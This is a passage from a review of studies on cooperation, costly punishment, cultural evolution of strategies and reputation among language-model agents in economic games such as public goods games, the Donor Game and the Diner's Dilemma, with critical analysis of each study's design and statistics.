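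Bin Tareaf draws a stronger conclusion, that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to groups of people. His evidence is that models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Punishment may have driven contributions down, but low contributions may also have attracted more punishment, or some models may play erratically in both stages. The two models that never punished fit the pattern, but their final contributions did not vary over 30 runs without punishment, so they might not have changed in any case.

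A better test would compare what each agent contributes after rounds in which others punished it with what it contributes after other rounds, but Bin Tareaf does not report this comparison. Elsewhere in the article, he withdraws his own explanation of how agents come to agree on a name, because the result changed when he gave each agent the list of names in a different order. He concludes that outcomes can support a claim about mechanism only if the experimenter also varies the features of the set-up that could have produced them. His explanation of the punishment results does not yet meet this standard.

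As Bin Tareaf points out, these results from small open-weight models do not show how frontier models would behave. There is also no consistent trend with size to extrapolate from. Without punishment, final contributions fell from 20 tokens in the two smallest Qwen3 models to zero in the largest, but rose from 9.6 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 15.8 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Bin Tareaf also switched off the Qwen3 models' optional deliberation mode, which could matter a lot because asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

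### Six sizes of Qwen 2.5

Teo ran a very similar game, described in neutral terms, on six sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5. At every size, final-round contributions were lower with punishment than without it.

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
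| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The ceiling matters less here, because every size had room for an increase of at least 4 tokens.

Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" was putting the agents off. Four of the sizes played the same game with the points labelled as deductions, fees, points or punishment. The figures with punishment in the table above come from the "deduction" version. The changes below are the contributions in each version minus the contributions without a punishment stage.

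| Parameters | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −2.20 | −3.21 | −3.65 | −1.91 |
| 7 billion | −1.97 | +0.47 | −2.49 | −2.99 |
| 14 billion | −2.18 | −4.74 | −6.55 | −1.77 |
| 32 billion | −0.51 | −2.52 | −2.14 | −0.03 |

Of the four labels, "punishment" produced the lowest contributions at 7 billion parameters but the highest at the other three sizes. Since harsher words did not consistently go with lower contributions, Teo concludes that the economic cost of the sanction lowers contributions, not the connotations of the word. However, the label mattered a good deal at some sizes. At 14 billion parameters, changing it moved contributions by up to 4.8 tokens, more than twice the effect of adding the "deduction" stage. Teo does not give margins of error for these averages, so some of the variation may be chance. Adding the stage lowered contributions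 in 15 of the 16 combinations of label and size, which is fairly convincing evidence of the direction of the effect in this model family, but its size is very uncertain.

### Punishing the contributors

The targeting slopes in Teo's results measure how the punishment an agent received varied with its contribution. The slopes were positive at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, meaning that agents who contributed more received more punishment. At 1.5 billion, each extra token contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. The 32-billion model aimed more of its punishment at low contributors, as most people do.

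This resembles antisocial punishment among people, but the measure is different. Herrmann and colleagues compared each target's contribution with the punisher's, while Teo's slope uses only the target's contribution, so it does not distinguish punishment by free riders from punishment by high contributors.

Revenge cannot explain punishment in round 1, before anyone has been punished. Teo argues that the models with the strongest antisocial pattern already showed it in that round, and so punished the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. That fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model's slope in round 1 was −0.54, so its agents began by punishing low contributors and only later punished high ones.

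Small models may also have misunderstood the task. An agent that treats the points as marks for good conduct would give most of them to the highest contributor. The slopes moved substantially when Teo changed the wording, which is consistent with a misunderstanding, but he did not test the agents' understanding directly. He presents the targeting results as secondary and in need of replication.

Agents answered in free text, and the software recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number, so the recorded amount of punishment is a lower bound. Teo thinks this hardly affects the slopes. Random failures would bring a slope closer to zero, in proportion to how often they happened, but would not change its sign.

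Poorly targeted punishment gives agents a reason to contribute less, and three of the four model sizes with the largest falls in contributions punished high contributors more than low contributors. But the 3-billion-parameter model, which had the largest fall, punished high and low contributors almost equally. Targeting therefore explains at most part of the falls.

### What the agents could see

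Punishment can influence an agent only through its prompt, and Teo's agents apparently read nothing about punishment when they decided how much to contribute. His appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, and none of the contribution prompts mentions punishment. They describe the common pot and list each round's contributions and the agent's own earnings. The punishment prompt comes after the contribution decision and shows only the current round's contributions.

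The appendix does not make clear whether the earnings were calculated before or after punishment. If they were calculated before, the punishment stage could not have influenced later contributions, and the falls would have to be due to chance. Contributions fell at all six sizes, so the earnings probably included the deductions.

In one printed example, an agent contributes 12 tokens, the others contribute 10, 14 and 8, and the agent earns 25.6. If the others had given it four punishment points, the next prompt would have shown earnings of 13.6 with no explanation. The agent might reasonably conclude that contributing is unprofitable. We would then learn little about how it responds to punishment it knows about, or to the threat of punishment.

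The same gap undermines Teo's test for retaliation. He correlated the punishment agents received in one round with the punishment they gave in the next, and found values between −0.13 and +0.12, which he takes to suggest that the agents were not retaliating. But the punishment prompt contained no record of earlier punishment, so agents did not know of any punishment to retaliate for, whereas people in the human experiments at least knew that someone had punished them. The design would produce a correlation near zero even if the model were strongly inclined to take revenge, so the results don't show whether the models would start feuds.

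Bin Tareaf does not specify whether his agents learned how much punishment they had received, so his results may have the same problem. The obvious next step is to vary whether agents learn this. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a public goods framework for language-model agents in which the experimenter can set how transparent punishment is.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) is a preliminary study of the Diner's Dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill equally are each tempted to order something expensive. The agents moved towards cooperation as explicit punishment costs increased.

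### Larger models in mixed groups

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used larger open-weight models, all from 2024. Each group had four agents, one each running on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The game had the usual ten rounds, a multiplier of 1.6 and a 3-to-1 punishment ratio. The prompts described the punishment stage, listed all players' earlier contributions and punishments, and gave each agent the sole objective of maximising its own score.

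Madmoun and Lahlou did not run the ten-round game without punishment, so they cannot show how much punishment added to contributions, but their figures allow an estimate of how much it reduced earnings. In one set of runs, agents contributed 48 percent of their endowment and finished with 184.4 tokens each. Contributions at that level would have earned each agent about 258 tokens before punishment, so punishment reduced each agent's earnings by roughly 73 tokens. Each agent would have had 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished, so the loss from punishment was larger than the gain of about 58 tokens from contributing.

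Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 contributed more than this when they played in groups of their own copies and could choose whether to have sanctions. Those agents had no stated goal, didn't know which round would be the last, and could reward one another. Any of these differences might have affected contributions.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that some of the punishment was misdirected. One Qwen agent noted in round 10 that others had punished it heavily although it had contributed about the average amount. It then decided to contribute nothing, because no more rounds would follow. Madmoun and Lahlou describe such final-round collapses as common. A DeepSeek agent punished another player for contributing 10 tokens when the others had contributed 12 to 15. A Mixtral agent chose not to punish in round 1 because doing so might start a cycle of retaliation.

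The study mainly tested whether agents could learn to cooperate by playing simpler games first. In the full curriculum, they played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson based on the results, and the software added it to the prompts for the next game. Each condition had about 30 runs.

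| Preparation for the ten-round game | Mean payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game | 199.0 |
| All three games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games, simplest first | 153.6 |
| All three games, simplest first, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4 percent because of its lessons. When the researchers replaced them with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, payoffs were higher than with no preparation. One of the original lessons recommended defecting from the first round because cooperation had collapsed in a three-round game. A DeepSeek agent cited the earlier lessons when it defected in round 1 of the new game, even though this game had ten rounds and allowed punishment. The researchers found such pessimism in 62 percent of the reasoning texts they classified from the full curriculum, and in fewer than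 5 percent of those from the version with generic advice.

The punishment rules were the same throughout, so the threat of punishment was not enough to offset a few sentences of discouraging advice. Small differences in what agents read beforehand can change how they play, which could also distort comparisons between models.

Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send a one-word message before they contributed. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent, but payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. The researchers suggest that payoffs fell because agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

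The payoff figures may not be comparable, though, because the runs with messages may have lasted six rounds instead of ten. With a multiplier of 4, messages brought contributions to 100 percent and payoffs to 480 tokens, which the researchers call optimal. Under their published rules, agents who all contribute everything earn 80 tokens a round, which comes to 800 tokens over ten rounds and 480 over six. If the message runs with the standard multiplier also lasted six rounds, messages would have raised earnings per round from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens.

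The researchers also ran the version with a multiplier of 4 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. Without messages, these models did not cooperate at all, even with a punishment stage, and earned 192.1 tokens. This is odd because at that multiplier each token returns exactly one token to the agent who contributed it, so an agent can help everyone else without losing anything.

### Punishing a stranger once

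These failures do not seem to happen because agents are unwilling to pay for punishment. In one-shot experiments on third-party punishment, an agent sees one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the offender. The agent is not a victim and will not benefit from any change in the offender's behaviour, so it has no financial reason to punish.

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 54 people. Each agent had a demographic and psychological profile and judged 60 proposals for dividing 30 dollars between two players. The agent could accept the division and keep a 10-dollar reward, or give up part of the reward to cancel the proposer's earnings.

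People punished less when the division was fairer or when punishing cost more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern, although they punished very unfair divisions even more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair divisions, largely regardless of the cost. Llama-3-8B also punished often, but its rate varied less between cases, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, found an even stronger tendency to punish in GPT-4o. The agents watched a player keep all of a 10-dollar endowment and could pay 2 dollars to remove 6 dollars from that player. Every agent without a persona paid to punish.

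GPT-4o agents had punished very little when they chose between groups with and without sanctions. In that game, they could spend their tokens on rewards instead, and the other players were contributing. The one-shot game had a single, obviously selfish player and no option to reward anyone. The same model can therefore look lenient or severe depending on the situation and its options.

A one-shot game is also much easier than the public goods game, where an agent has to choose among several possible targets, judge how much punishment is enough, and rely on the target to respond by contributing more. The experiments with Qwen 2.5 and with mixed groups suggest that punishment is more likely to fail because agents punish the wrong targets or the targets don't contribute more afterward than because agents are unwilling to pay for it.

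### Designing agents to behave like people

Cross and colleagues wanted to simulate human norm enforcement, so the 100 percent punishment rate was a problem. They added components to the agent one at a time until the simulation reproduced the main findings of two published human experiments. Each component was a question that the model answered before making its decision.

Agents given only a persona, made up of a background and personality traits, did not punish. The researchers then asked each agent what kind of person its partner was and how that partner might respond. With this addition, agents in a later trust game sent 22 percent more money to players who had punished the selfish player than to those who had not, as people do. The punishers also returned a larger share of what they received.

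The researchers then used these agents to predict how people would behave if nobody could see them punish. The punishment rate was 64.8 percent when the next player would learn of the decision and 48.9 percent when it was private. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for reputation, and the remaining punishment to moral motives. The agents did respond to visibility, but agents without personas punished every time, so the private rate depends heavily on the personas and is not good evidence of how often people would punish in private.

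The second simulation was a repeated public goods game, with and without the chance to gossip and to vote to exclude someone for a round. In the basic game, agents given personas and asked the question about their partners did not show the usual decline in contributions. The exclusion vote had no significant effect beyond that of gossip.

Cross and colleagues then added a question about the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings. Contributions in the basic game now fell from round to round, and agents contributed more when they could exclude one another than when they could only gossip. This fits the explanation that sanctions have little effect on models that already cooperate, since the exclusion vote mattered only once agents were inclined to free ride.

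Asking the GPT-4o agents how they felt did not have the same effect. Contributions rose in all versions of the game, and agents contributed less with the exclusion vote than with gossip alone. Anger helps make punishment credible in people, but the question about emotions did not make the simulation more human in this respect.

These results show that GPT-4o agents can respond to sanctions broadly as people do when their prompts lead them to consider their own interests and other players' likely behaviour. The researchers kept the components that made the agents' behaviour match the human data, so the model might not respond this way by default.

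## Punishment strategies passed on between generations of agents

In the experiments described so far, agents that punished the wrong players stayed in the game until it ended, and the next run started with the same model and prompts. People inherit rules about whom to punish, and often copy them from those who have done well. Two studies let language-model agents do something similar. In one, new agents read the strategies of the most successful earlier agents and then write their own. In the other, agents copy one another's strategies, but the researchers wrote those strategies and included punishment in half of them.

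### The Donor Game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the Donor Game. In each round, the software pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor chooses how many of its units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. The recipient can't give anything back, so giving benefits the donor only if later donors learn of it and give it more as a result. Helping those known to have helped others is called indirect reciprocity.

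Each agent starts with 10 units and alternates between the two roles for 12 rounds. Recipients can pass on what they have received, so wealth compounds. The table shows the average final resources if every donor always gives the same share of its units.

| Share given | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Twelve agents play this game in each of ten generations. Before the first game, every agent writes a one-sentence strategy. Agents do not know which round will be the last, so they cannot reason backwards from it. Receiving in the last round is an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, with every agent receiving last in one of the two games. The six agents with the highest average score survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and are prompted to modify these strategies to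 create their own.

Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent meets a former partner. This cannot be strictly true with 12 agents and 12 rounds, since each agent has only 11 others to meet. A repeat meeting probably matters little, because the donor's prompt doesn't list its earlier partners.

Ten generations of 12 rounds last much longer than a ten-round public goods game, but only strategies carry over between generations, while units and histories start afresh. Within a game, the printed prompt gives a donor its own strategy, both agents' resources and some of the recipient's history, but nothing about how others have treated the donor. An agent that others refuse to help therefore can't learn much from the experience. Refusals affect later behaviour mainly by determining which agents survive and whose strategies the newcomers read.

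### When refusing to help is good conduct

In the simplest theory of indirect reciprocity, each player has an image score. Giving raises the score, refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, and a donor knows the recipient's score with probability q. A player who refuses to help keeps c but later misses out on b if the next donor knows about the refusal, for an average loss of qb. Helping is therefore worthwhile if qb > c.

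In Vallinder and Hughes's version, recipients gain twice what donors give up (b = 2c), so the probability q that a donor knows the recipient's reputation must be more than one half. Donors see the recipient's latest donation in every round except the first, which easily satisfies this condition. Image scoring should therefore be able to keep out players who never give.

A strategy of checking scores and refusing to help defectors cannot keep out players who help everybody. These players are second-order free riders, since they leave it to others to refuse defectors. As long as nobody defects, they earn exactly as much as players who check scores, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. Once they are common enough, a defector can profit from their help, and cooperation breaks down.

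Image scoring also penalises the players who enforce it. Suppose Ben has refused to help others, and Anna refuses Ben for that reason. The next donor sees only that Anna refused someone, and refuses her too. A workable norm must take into account whom she refused. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) credits image scoring to Nowak and Sigmund, and credits Ohtsuki and Iwasa with the eight norms that can keep cooperation stable. All eight treat refusing a player with a bad reputation as justified punishment. The table compares them with image scoring for a donor who starts with a good reputation.

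| What the donor does | Image scoring | The eight stable norms |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient with a good reputation | Score rises | Reputation stays good |
| Refuses a recipient with a good reputation | Score falls | Reputation turns bad |
| Refuses a recipient with a bad reputation | Score falls | Reputation stays good |
| Helps a recipient with a bad reputation | Score rises | Depends on the norm |

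To apply such a norm, a donor needs to know about both the recipient and the recipient's previous partner. From round 4 onwards, Vallinder and Hughes show each donor what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner gave in the round before that, and what that partner's own partner gave one round earlier.

### Three models, five runs each

All the agents in a run used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times without costly punishment and five times with it. In the punishment version, a donor could spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient, instead of the usual 3x.

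Vallinder and Hughes published final resources as curves, not numbers. The approximate values below for Claude and Gemini come from the host's summary in their interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. The upper limit for GPT-4o comes from the plots in their later extended abstract (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025).

| Model | Final resources without punishment | Effect of adding punishment | Encounters in which agents punished |
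|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 3,000 to 5,000 | Increase | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | A few hundred | Large decrease | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Under 40 | Little change | 1.65% |

Compounding exaggerates the differences in generosity between the models, since a fourfold difference in the share given can produce a hundredfold difference in wealth. If each model's donors all gave the same share, then to reach their totals Claude's would have given about three quarters of their units, Gemini's a little under half, and GPT-4o's a fifth or less.

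Without punishment, only Claude's average rose over the generations, but two of its five runs failed to develop cooperation. Donations in the first generation averaged 44 and 47 percent in those two runs, and 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a population cannot recover. Five runs are too few to establish this, since the three most generous runs would be the three successful ones one time in ten even if initial generosity had no effect. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed, and all five GPT-4o runs declined.

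### What drove Claude's improvement

If norms against free riding were responsible, the more generous agents should have been more likely to survive. This was true in six generations of the most successful Claude run and two generations of the most successful GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as weak.

The newcomers may have mattered more than selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A Claude population could therefore become more cooperative without selection, because new agents revise the advice in a generous direction. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Running the same process with survivors chosen regardless of their earnings would help test it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition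 without selection for this reason, although in a different game.

Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not affect the pattern. Vallinder says in the interview that GPT-4o agents gave much more when he assigned them all a cooperative personality, but their giving still did not grow over the generations. He also tried mixing all three models in one population, which did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. He attributes this to the other agents becoming less generous after GPT-4o agents exploited them.

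### How the rules grew more elaborate

The evolved strategies in the paper mostly punish by giving less. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40 percent in the first round, then the average of the three donations it could see, kept between 10 and 70 percent. A tenth-generation agent started at 62 percent. After that, it took a weighted average, with 76 percent of the weight on the recipient's own donation, and added 19 percentage points. It had a separate rule for a recipient who "donated less than 24% in their last round".

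The other models' strategies changed too. Gemini's came to include a "dynamic forgiveness factor" but no exact amounts. One GPT-4o strategy opened with a donation of 20 percent in the first generation and 6 percent in the tenth, with a focus on "strategic resource preservation".

Claude's longer rules were not necessarily better at punishing. Under the tenth-generation rule, a recipient that had given nothing still received 25 percent of the donor's units. The first-generation rule could reduce this to 10 percent if earlier donations had also been low. The tenth-generation rule also called for larger donations in "the final 14% of rounds", although the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

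The rule also lacks justified punishment, a norm that would make donors more forgiving of a recipient that had given little to a stingy partner. If the recipient gave less than 24 percent, the donor ignores how the recipient's partner had behaved, so it treats a refusal to help a defector like any other refusal. If the recipient gave 30 percent, the donor does the opposite of what the norm requires, giving about 13 percentage points less when the partner had given 10 percent than when the partner had given 80 percent.

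Preliminary tests are consistent with this reading. Hughes says in the interview that Claude agents seemed to penalise agents that had refused to donate to a defector as much as agents that were simply selfish. Yet showing donors only the most recent donation weakened cooperation among Claude agents and eliminated Gemini's occasional improvements. The longer history must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting donors judge how generous the population was overall.

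### Punishment that Claude hardly used

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude could use costly punishment to increase cooperation further. This is doubtful because Claude agents rarely punished. The experiment had five runs of ten generations, and each generation played two 12-round games with six pairs, for a total of 7,200 encounters. If the published rate covers all of them, Claude agents punished about four times in the experiment, which is too few to have removed many free riders.

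The added instructions warned agents that "others may punish you too", and this threat alone may have made them more generous from the start. As in Bin Tareaf's experiment, there was no control in which agents read the same text but punishment had no effect.

Chance could also explain why, as the paper reports, more Claude runs improved substantially with the option of costly punishment than without it. If each run has a 60 percent chance of success, as the three successes in five without the option suggest, at least four out of five runs will succeed about a third of the time. The supplement adds ten Claude runs without costly punishment but none with it, so the comparison still relies on five runs with the option.

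The results for Gemini are easier to explain. Its agents punished in one encounter in seven, and each unit they spent destroyed three in total. Destroying units early in the game causes especially large losses, because nobody can then pass them on at double their value. Vallinder and Hughes do not report whom the Gemini agents punished, so the losses might come from punishing too often, choosing the wrong targets, or both.

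Selection also works against punishers unless their punishment changes how others behave, because survival depends on an agent's wealth relative to the other 11. A punisher gains on its target but falls behind the other 10.

### Boyd and Richerson's moralists

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed an answer to this problem in 1992. In their mathematical model, people interact repeatedly in groups. They first choose whether to cooperate, and can then give up an amount k of their own payoff to reduce someone else's by a larger amount p. Strategies that earn more become more common over time. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, by Kavindu Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, took four strategies from the model.

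| Strategy | When it cooperates | Whom it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cooperator | Only after someone has punished it | Nobody |
| Easy-going cooperator | Always | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Always | Defectors |
| Moralist | Always | Defectors, those who do not punish defectors, and those who let such non-punishers off |

Reluctant cooperators make punishment worthwhile, because a single punishment makes them cooperate from then on. But easy-going cooperators benefit just as much without giving up any payoff to punish, so they gradually replace the cooperator-punishers. Moralists stop this by punishing the easy-going cooperators too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm, a norm about how to respond to people who break norms.

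Suppose a group contains four moralists, k is 1 and p is 3. A moralist who fails to punish a defector saves 1 but may lose 9, because each of the other three can punish it. When everybody complies, there is nobody to punish, so moralists lose almost nothing by enforcing the norm. This works whatever the norm requires, so moralists could sustain a useless or harmful custom just as well. Boyd and Richerson therefore claimed that punishment could lead to the evolution of cooperation or anything else.

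### The strategies in a Diner's Dilemma

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested these strategies in the Diner's Dilemma. Four agents shared each bill, and each could order a budget or a premium dish. If the premium dish costs 12 dollars more, whoever orders it pays only 3 dollars of the difference.

The simulation had eight agents, all running on Llama-3-70B, in a town with a pub and a café. Each agent's prompt contained one of the four strategies. After each meal, agents could scold those who had ordered the premium dish. In a second round, moralists could scold those who had failed to scold in the first. Each scolding reduced the target's score and, by a smaller amount, the scolder's.

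Each agent then compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and either kept its strategy or copied the other's. The chance of copying was

1 / (1 + e^−(π_B − π_A))

where π_A is the agent's own payoff and π_B the other's. The chance is 50 percent if the payoffs are equal, 73 percent if the other agent is one point ahead and 95 percent if it is three points ahead.

The researchers ran six simulations of ten rounds, one for each combination of starting population and penalty. In two of them, the model set the size of the penalties.

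| Starting population | Penalties left to the model | p = 3, k = 1 | p = 6, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over by round 2 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

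Explicit penalties displaced the reluctant cooperators in all four simulations that used them, as the researchers expected from the original model. However, the simulations do not show that metanorms were necessary. Once only moralists and cooperator-punishers remain, everyone cooperates and both strategies earn the same, so agents copy one another at random. With only eight agents, either strategy can disappear by chance. Chance may also explain why moralists took over at different penalty levels in the two populations.

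The share of agents using each strategy does not show how often agents cooperate. A reluctant cooperator cooperates after it has been punished, so a population of only reluctant cooperators could order mostly budget meals or mostly premium ones.

### How much of this was emergent

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues instructed the moralists and cooperator-punishers to punish, though they present their results as norms emerging among language-model agents. Llama chose the dish its strategy called for every time and followed the punishment instructions very reliably, but a few lines of ordinary code could have done the same. The strategies spread through the copying formula, and the model's behaviour determined the payoffs.

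The experiment shows that Llama-3-70B can follow a fairly complicated rule about punishing non-punishers, at least after the researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompts. It provides much less evidence about whether Llama would invent such a rule or keep to it when punishing greatly reduced its own payoff. The model had much discretion only in the two simulations where it set the penalties, and reluctant cooperators came to dominate in both. The researchers think the model set the penalties too low.

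Vallinder and Hughes left far more to the agents, which wrote their own strategies without being told to punish anyone. The researchers still influenced the result by telling the agents in the prompts what their goal was, that the richer half would survive and what donors would know about recipients, but the agents came up with the weights, thresholds and penalties themselves. Letting the diners rewrite their strategies in the same way would test Boyd and Richerson's idea better, because it would show whether moralists keep the duty to punish or become easy-going cooperators.

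### Evidence from later models

All four models date from 2024, and neither experiment appears to have been rerun directly on later ones. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since one run of the Donor Game cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two studies from 2026 apply selection to newer models in other games.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models then turned these strategies into code. In populations of 12, the more successful types replaced the others until only one type remained. When the types started in equal numbers and there were no random errors, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve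 combinations of model and prompt. Their highest win rate was 70 percent, with strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini had written and then revised.

Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts this with GPT-4o's last place in the Donor Game and suggests that model generation matters. The difference between the games is a more likely explanation. In this prisoner's dilemma, each pair of strategies plays 1,000 rounds and can retaliate directly, so cooperation doesn't depend on reputation. GPT-4o had already done well in an earlier version of the test, where its cooperative strategies won 53 percent of the time with the standard prompt, against 49 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

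Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection over a much longer period, without sanctions. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant running a strategy that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini had written to serve either the group or the user. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy which model higher earners used and whom its strategy served. Assistants saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single anyone out for refusal or punishment.

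In public goods games with four players, 40 percent of users still had group-minded assistants at the end, and the population achieved 65 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. With 64 players, the figures were 11 and 4 percent. Part of this difference comes from the rules. With a multiplier of 2 in both cases, a contributor got back half of each token in four-player games but only about 3 percent in 64-player games.

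## Reputation, gossip and the refusal to cooperate with defectors

Donors in the Donor Game could punish a stingy recipient by giving less, which costs them much less than paying for a deduction. Suppose a gift costs the donor 1 token and brings the recipient 5. A donor who refuses to give saves 1 token and leaves the recipient 5 tokens worse off. To inflict the same loss at a 3-to-1 punishment ratio, the donor would have to spend about 1.7 tokens. Since punishing by refusing requires no sacrifice, second-order free riding should matter less.

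Refusing to cooperate with defectors works as a penalty only if agents know who defected. Someone has to notice the defection, remember it and report it truthfully, and the others have to act on the report. Each refusal also loses the gain from cooperating, which is 4 tokens here.

### RepuNet: bad names and broken ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), introduces RepuNet, a reputation system built for groups of 20 agents. After each encounter, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and revises any earlier judgement. It also writes one about itself, describing how it thinks others see it.

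The agent then decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip seemed unreliable. It then updates its opinion of the agent the gossip was about.

These opinions determine who plays with whom. Each agent keeps a list of others it is willing to meet again, and whenever its opinion of another agent changes, it decides whether that agent stays on the list. Gossip can cause a listener to drop a partner, but only a direct encounter can add one. The language model makes all these judgements in response to prompts, without a formula for computing scores.

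The agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, faced three dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save electricity, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement about sharing the returns. Ren and colleagues ran each version five times, ending each run once cooperation had stabilised. The table shows how often in the last five rounds agents cooperated, joined the programme or completed the investment as agreed.

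| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was 95 percent for both with the system, but without it was 10 percent for Qwen3 Plus and 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

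### What the altruists contributed

The prompts gave some agents in these populations a cooperative character from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as self-interested and often willing to gain at others' expense. In the electricity scenario, some descriptions nearly dictated the choice. One resident, for example, was "eager to explore the possibility of enrolling" in a scheme of this kind.

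Altruists alone did not sustain cooperation. Without the system, it fell to 9 percent, so most of them must have stopped cooperating. With the system, the rate was 93 percent, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated too. If all agents moved equally often, the self-interested ones cooperated in at least 86 percent of their moves, even if every altruist always cooperated. The true figure could be lower if isolated defectors played less, because excluding a defector raises the cooperation rate without changing anyone's behaviour.

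It is also unclear how much of the effect came from losing partners. Ren and colleagues show that cooperators formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated, but they did not test reputations without the power to cut ties. Writing about its own reputation after each encounter could also make an agent more cooperative, even if no one would refuse to play with it. The strong correlation between cooperation and reputation shows that agents judged one another fairly accurately, but not that they cooperated to be well regarded.

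Gossip added only two to four percentage points. In the electricity scenario, the only one where the researchers report the tone of gossip, about 90 percent of it was positive. Agents in a population of 20 can soon learn about one another directly, so gossip should matter more when they keep meeting strangers.

### ALIGN: public gossip among selfish agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested that situation without any altruists. The prompts described all the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and told them to care only about their own payoff. In each round of the main game, a donor could pay 1 token to give the recipient 5, or give nothing. No two agents met twice.

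Only the recipient saw what the donor did. In ALIGN, the system with gossip, the recipient then posted a message about the donor to a permanent public log. It had to choose one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism. Future donors could read the log and refuse to donate to an agent with a bad reputation.

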